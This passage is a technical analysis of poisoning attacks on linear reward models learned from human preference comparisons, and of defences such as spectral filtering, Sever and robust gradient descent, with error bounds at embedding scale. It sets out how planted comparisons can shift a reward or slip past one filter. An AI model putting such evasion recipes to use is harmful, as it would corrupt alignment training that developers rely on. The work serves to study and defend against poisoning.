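A small fraction of false comparisons can make the reward useless. Suppose an attacker invents comparisons in which the winner differs from the loser in exactly the direction opposite to the true weights θ*. The figures here assume Gaussian features and ignore sampling error. If 0.1% of the data is false and the difference vectors have length 64, the fitted weights θ lose 38% of their length. If 1% is false, a length of 41 cancels the true reward entirely, and whitened vectors reach that length once d exceeds about 1,700. What is left of θ is then mostly sampling error.

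Adding a new preference is harder for the attacker. If the planted vectors point only along a new direction, the model soon predicts their labels, so 1% of the data moves θ by at most 0.12 in that direction, about as much as label flips can. The attacker does much better with vectors that have a component of 20 along the new direction and 18 against θ*. The part against θ* keeps the planted labels hard to predict, so the gradients stay large. The fitted θ then has a component of only about 0.5 along θ*, instead of 1, and 0.45 along the attacker's direction.

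### Filtering the difference vectors before the fit

One family of defences cleans the difference vectors first and then fits the reward with a method that tolerates false labels. For linear regression, *Robust regression with covariate filtering* sets out the procedure as follows:

1. Pair up the data points at random and subtract one of each pair from the other, which makes the noise in the labels symmetric.
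2. Run the spectral filter on the whitened inputs, ignoring the labels.
3. Fit the remaining points with Huber regression, which penalises small errors quadratically and large ones only linearly.

Huber regression limits how much any one label can influence the fit, but that influence is also proportional to the norm of the input, which the filter is meant to limit. Logistic regression likewise limits the influence of labels but not of inputs.

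The two steps work together because logistic residuals are at most 1, which means the error bound for a filtered mean also applies to the gradient. If the planted comparisons add at most η to the variance in any direction, they shift the gradient by at most √(εη). For sub-Gaussian features, η is of order ε log(1/ε), so the bound is of order ε√log(1/ε), the same as for label flips.

In the running example, the limit is 0.07, the same as for the mean, and a shift of that size could move θ by about a third of its length. This is much better than losing the reward, but still twice the shift that flips along a single direction can cause.

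The error rates for Huber regression after filtering depend on the tails of the inputs. With known covariance, the error from corruption is of order ε√log(1/ε) for Gaussian inputs and ε^(1−1/k) for inputs with k bounded moments, where k is at least 4. If the developer knows the variance in each direction only to within a constant factor, the error rises to order √ε. The paper also shows that the error does not depend on ε when the false inputs have honest labels whose noise is independent of the inputs. For preference data, this suggests that strange responses matter much less if trustworthy annotators judge them, although the theorem doesn't apply directly because the randomness of a preference label depends on the logit, and therefore on the inputs.

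Awasthi and colleagues prove a version that covers logistic regression. They whiten the difference vectors with the covariance, filter them with the entropy method of Dong and colleagues, and run trimmed maximum likelihood on the rest. Trimming alone isn't enough because an invented comparison can have a label to which the model gives high probability, so its loss is low and trimming keeps it. Their proof for false labels also requires the vectors x in the remaining false comparisons to be genuine, which limits how closely those vectors can align with one another. Filtering restores such a limit, because a planted group of vectors that adds little variance cannot align closely either.

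With one vote per pair, the error is of order ε log(1/ε), the same as for label corruption. However, unlike trimming alone, the filter requires a known covariance.

### Filtering the gradients

The other family of methods applies robust mean estimation to the gradients. The gradients from genuine comparisons average to zero at the true θ*, up to sampling error, so a developer who could robustly estimate that average at any θ would know which direction to move θ.

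In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) replace the average gradient in gradient descent with a robust mean. At each step, their algorithm computes every data point's gradient at the current θ, uses the robust mean of these gradients to update θ, and pulls θ back if it leaves a fixed ball. For logistic regression, the ball keeps the curvature away from zero. The robust mean is Lai, Rao and Vempala's 2016 method, which introduces a factor of √log d into the error.

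Gradient descent can work with an inexact gradient. Each step multiplies the distance to θ* by some κ < 1 and adds the error of the gradient estimate, so the final distance is the gradient error divided by 1 − κ. In linear regression, the gradient estimate gets worse the further θ is from θ*, because the residuals grow. Logistic regression avoids this problem because its residuals are bounded. Prasad and colleagues prove an error of order √(ε log d) for logistic regression, given enough data.

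Their proof uses a fresh batch of data at each step, which they describe as a theoretical convenience. Two later papers try to reduce the number of steps. In *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, Marchis and Loh (2025) add momentum and find that it reduces the number of steps by only a constant factor when the loss has curvature in every direction. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) reports faster convergence than robust gradient descent on a logistic regression with 10 features and 1,000 data points, with randomised labels as the corruption.

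Sever, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, filters less often. It first fits the model in the ordinary way, then filters the gradients at the fitted θ, and refits if it has deleted anything. For a linear reward the procedure is:

```
input: comparisons (x_i, o_i), threshold R
S = all comparisons
repeat:
    θ = logistic fit on S
    g_i = −o_i σ(−o_i θ·x_i) x_i for each i in S
    m = average of the g_i
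    λ, v = top eigenvalue and eigenvector of their covariance
    if λ ≤ R: return θ
    score_i = (v · (g_i − m))² for each i in S
    T = random number between 0 and the largest score
    delete from S every comparison with score_i ≥ T
```

Diakonikolas and colleagues give two reasons for filtering only after a full fit. A pass of the filter takes longer than a gradient step, and when they filtered at every step without restoring the points already deleted, few passes removed anything.

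Sever is guaranteed to return a θ at which the slope of the true loss is at most of order σ√ε, where σ² bounds the variance of the genuine gradients in every direction. If the loss has curvature, θ is then within order √ε of θ*. The variance bound is a mild assumption for logistic regression. Residuals are at most 1, so if the difference vectors have variance at most 1 in every direction, the gradients do too. Sever needs only an upper bound on the variance, whereas filtering the difference vectors at the better rates requires the exact variance. For logistic loss without a curvature assumption, the Sever paper proves only that the loss exceeds the best possible by order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

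The developer can improve on the √ε rate by starting from a good fit. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* describes a correction for linear regression that takes one gradient step from an initial estimate, using a robust mean of the gradients. Repeating the correction reduces the error from √ε to ε log(1/ε) for sub-Gaussian data, because near the true weights the genuine gradients have almost the same known variance in every direction, which allows a much tighter threshold. Something similar should hold for a linear reward, because at θ* the covariance of the genuine gradients equals the curvature matrix. The developer can compute that matrix from θ and the difference vectors, if those vectors are clean enough.

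### One round on planted comparisons

The gradient combines the difference vector x with the residual, so a filter on gradients can detect comparisons that both have an unusual direction and contradict the model. A filter on x can use only the direction.

Suppose the attacker plants 1,000 comparisons and labels them all as wins. Each is a vector with a component of 4 along a new direction, 3 in the direction opposite θ*, and ordinary random values in all other directions. The planted part has length 5, which is long for a single direction, but each vector's total length is still about 64.

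Fitting all 100,000 comparisons gives θ a component of about 0.84 along θ*, where the true value is 1, and 0.16 along the new direction, where the true value is 0. The combined error is 0.23. The planted comparisons have a logit of 4 × 0.16 − 3 × 0.84 ≈ −1.9, so the fitted model assigns their labels a probability of only 13%, and their residuals are about 0.87.

| | Difference vectors | Gradients |
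|---|---|---|
| Variance of genuine data along the planted direction | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Variance that the planted comparisons add | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Top eigenvalue, clean sample | 1.45 | 0.33 |
| Top eigenvalue, with planted comparisons | 1.45 | 0.42 |

The eigenvalues come from random matrix theory and do not include sampling error in θ. The top eigenvalue of the difference vectors is no higher than in clean data, so a filter with the corrected threshold of 1.52 stops without deleting anything. The top eigenvalue of the gradients is 0.42, which exceeds the threshold of about 0.35 that would give the same margin over clean data. The planted comparisons stand out far more in the gradients because their residuals have an average square of 0.75, while genuine residuals have an average square of only about 0.21, since the model either predicts the label or is unsure.

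The average gradient is zero at the fitted θ, so each score is the squared projection of a gradient onto the top eigenvector, which lies close to the planted direction. The planted gradients have size about 0.87 × 5 = 4.3, so they score about 19, or somewhat less in practice because the eigenvector is slightly off. A genuine comparison scores 0.19 on average. A cut-off of 9 deletes nearly all the planted comparisons and only about five genuine ones. After refitting, θ is back near θ*, apart from sampling error.

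Gradient filtering also has a weakness, since it can miss planted comparisons that the model fits well. Suppose the 1,000 planted vectors have length 64 and all point along the new direction. The fit moves only 0.06 in that direction, but this gives each planted comparison a logit of 3.9, so the model predicts its label with 98% confidence. The residual is then only 0.02, so the planted comparisons add just 0.016 to the variance of the gradients. Sever returns this θ unchanged, and more rounds would not help. The result is within Sever's guarantee because the true gradient shifts very little, but an attacker who wanted to make one response win has succeeded. A filter on the difference vectors deletes these comparisons immediately, because they raise the variance along the new direction to about 41.

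Label flips are hard to detect with either method. In the running example, flipping the 1,000 comparisons furthest out along a neutral direction raises the gradient variance in that direction from 0.21 to 0.22, far below the top eigenvalue of the clean gradients' covariance. A developer who fears invented comparisons has good reason to run both filters, but still needs a fit that tolerates some flips.

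### Sever's original experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on ordinary prediction tasks, using ridge regression and a support vector machine (a linear classifier). They added outliers to clean data without replacing any genuine points. They used a simpler filter than the one in the theory, running it for a fixed number of rounds and deleting a fixed share of the highest-scoring points in each. They set that share using the true ε.

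Sever's best-known result is on the Enron spam data, which has 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. With no outliers, the classifier's error was 3%. With 1% outliers, Sever's highest error over 96 attack settings was 7.3%, while the highest errors of the other defences tested ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. Those defences deleted points by rules such as longest input, highest loss or longest gradient. On a drug-design dataset with 410 features and 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 on clean data.

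In the regression tests, most of these simpler defences did worse than no defence. The planted points had ordinary lengths and losses, so the defences mostly deleted genuine data and gave the remaining outliers more weight. Any rule that scores comparisons one at a time could fail the same way, because it ignores whether suspicious gradients agree in direction.

With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error on the spam data rose to 13.5%. Six of the 48 attacks caused this increase. In these attacks, the first fit classified some outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero. After the filter deleted the other outliers, the model began to misclassify the remaining ones, and their scores became large. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six attacks. Logistic gradients are never exactly zero, but a planted comparison that the model predicts well can go undetected in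 the first round for a similar reason.

Prasad and colleagues tested robust gradient descent on synthetic classification data. They created outliers by flipping the labels of one class and multiplying its inputs by the square of the dimension. Ordinary logistic regression got nearly every test point wrong, and a support vector machine got about half wrong. The robust method's error grew only in proportion to ε. The test does not show how well the method handles plausible difference vectors, because a crude limit on vector length would have removed outliers this extreme.

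### A procedure for preference data

Mandal and colleagues combine these pieces for preferences. Their Algorithm 1 first estimates a linear reward in five steps, each of which guards against a different failure, and then trains a policy.

1. Split the comparisons at random into three equal parts, for estimating the covariance, fitting the reward and training the policy. The split keeps the developer from whitening a sample with its own covariance.
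2. Estimate the covariance of the difference vectors robustly from the first part, so that planted vectors cannot distort the whitening.
3. Whiten the difference vectors in the second part with this estimate, so that one threshold suits every direction.
4. Run the spectral filter on the whitened vectors. This removes planted vectors that are long enough, and aligned well enough, to raise the variance.
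5. Run trimmed maximum likelihood on the comparisons that remain, with a cap on the length of θ. Trimming removes comparisons whose labels strongly contradict the rest, including flipped labels that the filter cannot detect.

Whitening affects only which comparisons the procedure keeps, because the likelihood in the last step converts the whitened vectors back to the original features. The procedure also needs coverage in every direction.

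The split gives less protection than it appears to, because, as *Robust regression with covariate filtering* points out, an attacker who has read the whole dataset can create dependence between its parts. It also leaves only a third of the comparisons for the reward fit, which in the running example raises the sampling error from about 45% to 78% of the length of θ. That increase is about as large as the worst damage that planted comparisons can do after filtering if they make up 1% of the data. A developer who can generate trusted unlabelled pairs can estimate the covariance from them and use all the comparisons for the fit.

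Trusted pairs also solve a more serious problem with the second step. The robust covariance estimator that Mandal and colleagues rely on runs in polynomial time, but nobody could run it on thousands of features. Their filter also uses only difference vectors, so it would miss the 1,000 planted comparisons of length 5 in the example above. Trimming would remove some of them, because their loss is about 2, but many genuine upsets have a loss as high. Adding a round of gradient filtering after the fit would correct much of this weakness, and it requires only one more eigenvalue computation and a refit.

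The table gives the part of the error in θ that comes from corruption, up to constants, assuming enough data and enough curvature.

| Method | Threat | Assumptions on the features | Error in ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | False labels | Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Logistic regression | Whole comparisons | Whitened, length about √d | ε√d, until the reward is gone |
| Trimmed maximum likelihood | False labels | Sub-Gaussian, covariance may be unknown | ε log(1/ε) |
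| Covariate filter, then Huber regression (numerical labels) | Whole data points | Known covariance, k ≥ 4 bounded moments | ε^(1−1/k), or ε√log(1/ε) if sub-Gaussian |
| The same, with covariance known to a constant factor | Whole data points | Bounded fourth moments | √ε |
| Covariate filter, then trimmed maximum likelihood | Whole comparisons | Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | ε log(1/ε) |
| Sever | Whole comparisons | Gradients with bounded variance | √ε |
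| Robust gradient descent | Added comparisons | Bounded eighth moments | √(ε log d) |
| Reward steps of Mandal and colleagues | Whole comparisons | Sub-Gaussian, coverage in every direction, covariance estimated robustly | ε·exp(√log(1/ε)) |

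## What the guarantees promise at the dimension of embeddings

Rates such as ε log(1/ε) leave out constants, and in some theorems those constants depend on the dimension d. The theorem that Awasthi and colleagues prove for a known covariance is the simplest case, because d affects only the number of comparisons required, which is at least of order d/ε². The theorems of Mandal and colleagues cover every step from corrupted preferences to a trained policy, and d appears in several other places in their bounds. With 4,096 features, whether a theorem guarantees anything depends on these other factors of d.

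### From the reward to the policy

Mandal and colleagues bound the policy loss, which is the average true reward of a target policy minus that of the learned one. In their setting, an agent makes H decisions in a row, each with a reward that is linear in d features. A chatbot that writes one response makes one decision, so the figures here use H = 1. Longer sequences multiply the bounds by powers of H. Feature vectors have length at most 1, and weight vectors have length at most √d. With d = 4,096, every reward lies between −64 and 64, so the policy loss can't exceed 128 and a bound above 128 gives no information.

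The bounds depend on how well the data cover the features. Uniform coverage, the strongest assumption, requires the difference vectors to vary in every direction by at least an amount proportional to ξ. A relative condition number of α means the target policy's comparisons vary at most α times as much as the data in any direction, so directions the target policy never uses do not matter. The generalised coverage ratio ν restricts only the target policy's average feature vector, which must lie in directions where the data vary a lot.

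| Coverage assumption | Bound on the policy loss | Comparisons required | Bound for d = 4,096, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ξ | (1 + √d) ε^(1−o(1)) / ξ | poly(d)/ε² | over 600, with the largest possible ξ |
| Relative condition number, α | d√(αε) + d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4) | poly(d)/ε³ | about 570 |
| Generalised coverage ratio, ν | ν d^(3/2) √ε | d⁴ν⁴/ε² | about 26,000 |

The last column sets α, ν and all constants to 1, and every bound in it is vacuous. The second bound falls below 128 only if ε is under 1/d, or 0.024%, and the third only if fewer than one comparison in 4 million is false. The third also needs about 3 × 10¹⁸ comparisons at ε = 1%. Setting ν to 1 is also optimistic, because ν is about d²/16, or a million, if the data vary equally in all directions and the target policy's average feature vector has length 1.

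Most of these factors come from learning the policy on corrupted data, and a developer who only fits a reward avoids them. In the theorem behind the second row, the reward estimate contributes √(αε) d^(1/4) + √(αd/n), up to constants. The first term is 0.8 at ε = 1%. One false comparison can change the log-likelihood by as much as the largest logit, which is of order √d, and the proof takes a square root, which gives the d^(1/4).

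The √d in the first row seems avoidable. The proof assumes that the best achievable reward changes by up to √d for each unit of error in θ. For a single decision, that reward changes by at most 1 per unit, because a policy's average reward is an average of θ·φ and φ has length at most 1. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves directly that a policy always picking the response with the highest estimated reward loses at most 2‖θ̂ − θ*‖.

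*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several agents that act together, each with its own preferences and linear reward. The paper bounds the Nash gap, the sum over agents of what each could gain by changing only its own behaviour. Under uniform coverage the bound grows almost linearly in ε, though the theorem contains a factor of √d that the summary table omits.

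Their weaker assumption, unilateral coverage, requires the data to cover one equilibrium (a joint policy that no agent gains by leaving on its own) and every change a single agent could make to it. The corruption term is then of order d^(3/4)√ε per agent. With the coverage constants at 1, that comes to about 100 for d = 4,096 and ε = 1%, while an agent could gain at most 128. Computing such an equilibrium is intractable in general, so Nika and colleagues also prove the same dependence on d and ε for a looser kind of equilibrium that a faster algorithm can find. They leave open whether √ε is the best possible rate without uniform coverage.

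### Coverage when features have bounded length

The reward estimate has its own theorem under uniform coverage. Mandal and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most L and that the difference vectors have variance at least ξL in every direction. If ξ ≥ 5ε, the error in θ is at most of order

(ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))),

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The formula contains no d, but ξ depends on d.

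With L = 1, the variances of the difference vectors sum to at most 4, so the smallest is at most 4/d, or 0.00098 for d = 4,096. The condition ξ ≥ 5ε then requires ε to be at most 0.8/d, which is about 0.02%, or 20 comparisons in 100,000.

Even a limit of 20 comparisons is optimistic, because the variances sum to 4 only if the two responses in every pair have exactly opposite features. If both responses are independent samples from the same model, the sum is at most 2 and the limit drops to 10. Real embeddings also have very uneven variances. If the k-th variance is proportional to 1/k, as in the power laws described earlier, the smallest is about one-ninth of the average, and the limit is one or two comparisons.

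This restriction matters for rare features, like those of a sparse autoencoder. If the two responses differ along some direction in only one comparison in 4,096, always by 2, the variance there is 4/d, as large as coverage allows. Yet an attacker who controls more than 0.024% of the comparisons can overwrite every comparison that contains this difference.

Sub-Gaussian features are much safer, because many comparisons contribute to the variance in every direction. Deleting the 1% of Gaussian data furthest out along a direction removes only about 8% of the variance there, whatever the dimension. This is why the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues needs no condition linking ε to 1/d.

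### The cost of rescaling

Rescaling the features relaxes the condition on ε. If a developer multiplies every feature vector by 51, L becomes 51, the largest possible ξ becomes 0.05, and the theorem holds for ε = 1%. But the error bound contains exp(2L), which becomes exp(102).

That factor comes from the curvature of the logistic loss. A comparison with logit z contributes curvature proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is at least e^(−|z|)/4. For every comparison, the proof uses the smallest value this bound takes over the permitted logits. Weights of length at most 1 allow logits up to 2L in magnitude, so that value is e^(−2L)/4.

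| L | Largest possible ξ | Largest ε allowed | Typical logit, if θ has length 1 | exp(2L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02% | 0.03 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.16% | 0.25 | 9 × 10⁶ |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.63% | 1 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 51 | 0.050 | 1% | 1.6 | 2 × 10⁴⁴ |

The first row assumes annotators who choose almost at random, and the later rows give bounds too large to be informative. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so a bound must be below 2 to be informative. With the leading constant set to 1 and δ = 5%, even the first row's bound is below 2 only if fewer than one comparison in 100,000 is false (ε < 10⁻⁵).

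The published bound may also be too small. The step that produces exp(2L) requires the weight vector θ to have length at most about 1, but the algorithm allows lengths up to √d. With L = 1, logits could then reach 128, and the same step would give e^128. The proof also ends with a term proportional to ε/ξ², which the theorem statement omits. At ξ = 4/d, the extra factor of 1/ξ is about 1,000, so the omitted term is by far the larger one. Zhou and colleagues had already found that an earlier version of the paper left out the curvature factor because of an error in the proof.

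In practice the curvature is an average over all comparisons. It is about 0.21 in the running example, and a few very large logits hardly lower it. A developer can compute this average from the fitted model. On data with ordinary logits, the exponential factor overstates the damage by many orders of magnitude.

### Corrupted labels that are also private

Zhou and colleagues consider annotators who want to keep their preferences private. Before an annotator submits a label, a randomiser flips it with a known probability, so nobody can be sure what any one person chose. A privacy parameter sets the strength of the protection, and at the common setting of 1, the probability of a flip is 27%. The fit then rescales the labels to undo the flips on average.

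The rescaling multiplies each label by c = 1/(1 − 2 × 0.27) ≈ 2.2. If an attacker changes a label before it is randomised, the randomiser shrinks the change by a factor of c on average, and the rescaling cancels this. If the attacker changes the label afterwards, for example by breaking into the database, the rescaling magnifies the change 2.2 times. The developer therefore has to know where in the pipeline an attacker could change labels. Sampling error grows by a factor of c in both cases, so private labels require c² ≈ 4.7 times as many comparisons.

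The attacker in their theorems changes only labels. Under uniform coverage, with difference vectors of length at most 1, the error in θ is at most of order

α/(γξ) + (c/(γξ)) √(log(1/δ)/n),

where α is now the share of false labels, ξ the smallest variance, and γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) the smallest curvature when θ has length at most B. An attacker who acts after the randomiser multiplies the first term by c. Zhou and colleagues point out that the bound has no explicit d but depends on it through ξ. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the first term is at least αd/γ. In whitened units, and apart from γ, this is α√d, or 0.64 at 1%.

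That is the figure for an attacker who writes whole comparisons, and it is 13 times the bound of about 0.05 derived earlier for label flips on Gaussian features. The theorem's bound is larger because it assumes only that features have bounded length, and label flips on rare features can do that much harm. With d = 4,096 and constants set to 1, the bound is smaller than 2B, the largest possible error, only when α is below 0.011%, whatever the value of B.

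Without uniform coverage, Zhou and colleagues bound the covariance-weighted distance by a multiple of √α/γ plus sampling error. Apart from the factor of 1/γ, this matches the √ε rate for data with bounded variance. Converting the bound to one on policy loss multiplies it by √d, and the result is again vacuous for every B at 1% false labels.

### Sampling error and the attacker's share

Most of these problems don't arise when the features are whitened and sub-Gaussian and the logits are ordinary. It then remains to compare the sampling error, of order √(d/n), with the error that corruption causes.

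The requirement n ≥ d/ε² ensures that √(d/n) is at most ε. For d = 4,096, it gives about 41 million comparisons at ε = 1% but only 1.6 million at ε = 5%. The theorem requires more data when fewer comparisons are false because it then guarantees a more accurate estimate. Mandal and colleagues note that most of their bounds are the sum of a corruption term and a term of order 1/√n, and that they assume a large n to keep the statements simple. With less data than the theorem requires, the developer still gets an estimate, but most of its error comes from sampling.

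Without a filter, the corruption error in the mean can reach ε√d, or 0.64. Sampling error also grows with √d, so the corruption error can exceed it once ε is above 1/√n, whatever the dimension. With 100,000 comparisons, that threshold is about 316 false ones.

Ignoring constants, the ideal filter lowers the corruption error to about 0.02. But at n = 100,000, a real filter can still miss planted points that move the mean by about 0.07.

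The datasets behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* show what sizes are realistic. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their reward models on 26 million of them. The stage that involved human annotators accumulated about 1 million pairs. Their models are fine-tuned networks, so the figures here describe a hypothetical linear reward fit to the same number of pairs with d = 4,096.

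| Comparisons | Sampling error of the mean | ε at which unfiltered corruption does more harm | Shift that 1% planted points can hide from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.32% | 0.07 |
| 1 million (stage with human annotators) | 0.06 | 0.10% | 0.04 |
| 26 million (used for training) | 0.013 | 0.02% | 0.02 |
| 41 million (d/ε²) | 0.010 | 0.016% | 0.015 |

The last column covers points planted along an ordinary direction chosen without looking at the genuine data. An attacker who replaces genuine points with their mirror images can shift the mean by 0.053 at any sample size without raising the variance. This shift exceeds the sampling error once there are more than about 1.5 million comparisons. At 1% corruption, collecting more data is the best way to improve a filtered estimate based on 100,000 comparisons, but with tens of millions, corruption is the main limit on its accuracy.

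Most of the datasets in the experiments described earlier are near the first row. At d = 4,096, the 102,000 comparisons that Shi and colleagues used satisfy n ≥ d/ε² only if ε is at least 20%, and the 550,000 comparisons of Luo and colleagues satisfy it only if ε is at least about 9%. The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, however, requires ε to be below a small constant that they do not specify.

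Larger datasets bring other risks. If the 40 sources were equally large, a single poisoned source would supply 2.5% of the pairs. Liu and colleagues also used language models for much of the labelling, with no human annotators in the second stage. A bias shared by those models would mislabel far more than 1% of the pairs, all in the same direction.

### Logits and preference probabilities

With whitened features, the typical error in a logit is the gradient shift divided by the curvature. Multiplying this error by the slope of σ gives the error in the predicted preference probability. The slope averages about 0.21 when logits have a standard deviation of 1, and the curvature is also 0.21, so the division and multiplication nearly cancel. A gradient shift of 0.07 therefore changes the predicted probability of a typical comparison by about 7 percentage points.

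| Source of error, n = 100,000 and ε = 1% | Gradient shift | Typical logit error | Typical error in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.09 | 0.45 | 9 points |
| Ideal filter, constants dropped | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2 points |
| Label flips along one direction | 0.03 | 0.14 | 3 points |
| Planted comparisons that the filter misses, upper bound | 0.07 | 0.34 | 7 points |
| Planted comparisons with no filter | up to 0.64 | 1 or more | 21 points or more |

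A reward that gives every response the same score is off by 21 points, so the reward in the last row is useless. The rewards in the other rows still rank most pairs correctly.

As with label flips, these averages do not apply to a response the attacker targets. The planted comparisons of length 5, which the filter on difference vectors misses, moved θ by 0.16 along the attacker's direction. This changes the logit of a whitened difference vector x₀ by 10 if x₀ has length 64 and points in that direction.

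Part of this damage is unavoidable, even with unlimited data and computing time. Suppose two possible true weight vectors differ only by 0.12 along x₀. On ordinary Gaussian comparisons, their predicted probabilities then differ by 2 percentage points on average. By flipping 1% of the labels, an attacker can give the data from either vector the same distribution, halfway between the two, so no method can tell which vector is the true one. Their logits for x₀ differ by 0.12 × 64 ≈ 7.8, so any method is off by at least 3.9 for at least one of them.

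In general this minimum error is about ε√d/0.165, where 0.165 is the average change in probability for each unit that θ moves. Robust methods therefore remove the factor of √d from average errors but not from the error on a response chosen in advance. The plain logistic fit is already within a factor of about two of this minimum, since flips along x₀ change its logit by about 8. At d = 4,096, the minimum is below 1 logit only if fewer than about 0.26% of the labels are false.

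### When the covariance is unknown

The better rates for sample corruption assume that the developer knows the covariance of the genuine difference vectors. If the developer knows the genuine variance only to within a factor of 2, a filter can't detect planted points that raise the variance by 5%.

With unlimited computing time, d/ε² samples are enough for linear regression with Gaussian inputs to reach an error of order ε, even if the covariance is unknown. In 2019 Ilias Diakonikolas, Weihao Kong and Alistair Stewart gave evidence that fast algorithms need far more samples. They studied statistical query algorithms, which work from averages over the data and include most known methods, and proved that any such algorithm that runs in polynomial time and uses substantially fewer than d² samples has an error of at least order √ε.

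They also gave a fast algorithm that matches the known-covariance rate if given roughly d²/ε² extra unlabelled samples, which is about 170 billion for d = 4,096 and ε = 1%. The result concerns numerical labels. Preference labels carry less information, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier.

For their covariance step, Mandal and colleagues use a 2024 theorem by Diakonikolas, Samuel Hopkins, Ankit Pensia and Stefan Tiegel. The efficient algorithms it supports need a certificate, in the form of a polynomial written as a sum of squares, that the data have thin tails in every direction. Before 2024, researchers had such certificates only for particular families of distributions, including the Gaussian. The theorem shows that every sub-Gaussian distribution has one. This widens the range of data for which polynomial-time methods can come close to error ε, but it does not reduce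 the number of samples they need.

As Mandal and colleagues quote it, the algorithm has a parameter t, a power of 2, and needs a number of samples polynomial in d^t. The relative error of the covariance is of order t ε^(1−2/t). At ε = 1%, t ε^(1−2/t) is 0.4 for t = 4 and 0.25 for t = 8, and larger t gives no improvement. For d = 4,096, d⁴ is 3 × 10¹⁴ and d⁸ is 8 × 10²⁸.

The sample size in their theorem on the reward, of order d/ε², is too small for the covariance step and for their lemma that the whitened data are stable, which requires about d³/ε², or 7 × 10¹⁴ comparisons. Their later result on the policy requires poly(d)/ε² comparisons. That could cover the d³ but not the covariance step, which needs a power of d that grows as ε shrinks. The covariance step is the main obstacle, since the d³ is probably an artefact of the proof: Awasthi and colleagues get the property they need from d/ε²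 samples when the covariance is known.

Trusted unlabelled pairs remove the need for billions of comparisons, because a covariance estimated from m clean pairs has a relative error of about 2√(d/m). That error is 13% with a million pairs and falls to 4.6%, or ε log(1/ε) for ε = 1%, with about 8 million. Under the √(εα) rule quoted earlier, where α was the relative error of the covariance, a million pairs already limit the error in a robust mean to about 0.04, compared with 0.1 under √ε. A developer who has neither trusted pairs nor billions of comparisons should expect errors of order √ε.

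Work on learning binary classifiers also uses a clean reference sample. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) let an attacker replace a fraction η of the labelled examples and give the learner separate clean examples without labels. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted data can have an error of 2η, because it may be wrong on genuine examples that make up a fraction η of that data and also on the genuine examples that the attacker overwrote.

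Their algorithm sometimes chooses at random between rules, which brings the error down to η plus any chosen margin. For a linear rule on Gaussian data, its running time is d raised to a power of about 1/margin², which is around 100 for a margin of 10%. They also assume that genuine labels follow the rule exactly. Preference labels rarely do, because people often disagree about close calls.

### Why the theory stops at linear rewards

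With a linear reward, the difference vectors stay the same as θ changes, so a developer can filter them once to limit an attacker's effect on the loss, and the result holds for every θ. The loss is also convex, and coverage gives it curvature. If the developer instead trains all the layers of a neural network, the gradients depend on the current weights, so a group of comparisons that looks harmless at one setting of the weights could be harmful at another. The loss also has many minima, and no assumption about the data guarantees curvature at the minimum that training finds.

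Nika and colleagues give two reasons for limiting themselves to linear rewards. First, robust maximum likelihood methods exist only for generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. Second, the robust reinforcement learning methods that handle general functions measure corruption by how much it changes observed rewards and transitions, a measure that is not well defined when the data contain only preferences.

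Mandal and colleagues also rely on linear rewards when learning the policy. With linear rewards, the value of the best policy is a convex function of θ, because it is the maximum of many linear functions. Their two methods for weaker coverage search for the least favourable θ that still fits the data, and convexity guarantees that the search succeeds. Rewards that are not convex in their parameters would need a new kind of proof. Mandal and colleagues expect that their method for uniform coverage could be extended to general functions, but they know of no comparable results under weaker coverage.

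Zhou and colleagues hope that linear results can serve as benchmarks for larger models. They tested one prediction of the linear theory on GPT2-large, a 2019 language model, and found that labels corrupted after the privacy step did more damage than labels corrupted before it, as predicted. This supports the theory's ranking of the two kinds of corruption, but it does not show that its error rates hold for larger models.

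A linear reward on frozen features satisfies the formal conditions only if people's preferences are linear in those features. If the best linear reward's predicted preference probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average, the labels have the same distribution as labels from a perfect linear model with about 5% of them changed. That 5% counts as corruption in the theorems, in addition to any corruption from an attacker. Choosing better features could therefore improve the guarantee more than removing an attacker who corrupts 1% of the data.

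## What the computation costs

Filtering the data for a linear reward takes little computation. In the running example, the difference vectors fit in a laptop's memory, and a GPU finds the direction of largest variance in under a second. Extracting the embeddings, which a linear reward needs anyway, takes several hundred thousand times as much computation. The computation for filtering becomes substantial only when a developer wants the same protection for a model whose lower layers are also trained.

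### Counting the operations

The 100,000 difference vectors with 4,096 features contain about 410 million numbers, or 1.6 GB at four bytes each. Computing their covariance takes n·d² ≈ 1.7 trillion multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition). This takes about 0.2 seconds on a data-centre GPU that performs 10 trillion a second, and 17 seconds on a processor that performs 100 billion a second.

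The filter needs only the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and power iteration finds both without forming the covariance matrix. It starts from a random direction v, computes v·(xᵢ − m) for every comparison, and sums the centred vectors xᵢ − m, weighted by these numbers. The sum, rescaled to length 1, is the new v. Each step takes 2·n·d multiply-adds, or 0.8 billion. Each step also scales the part of v along each eigenvector in proportion to its eigenvalue. With 1,000 planted points at distance 64, the top eigenvalue is 41.5 and the others are below about 1.45, so three or four steps are enough.

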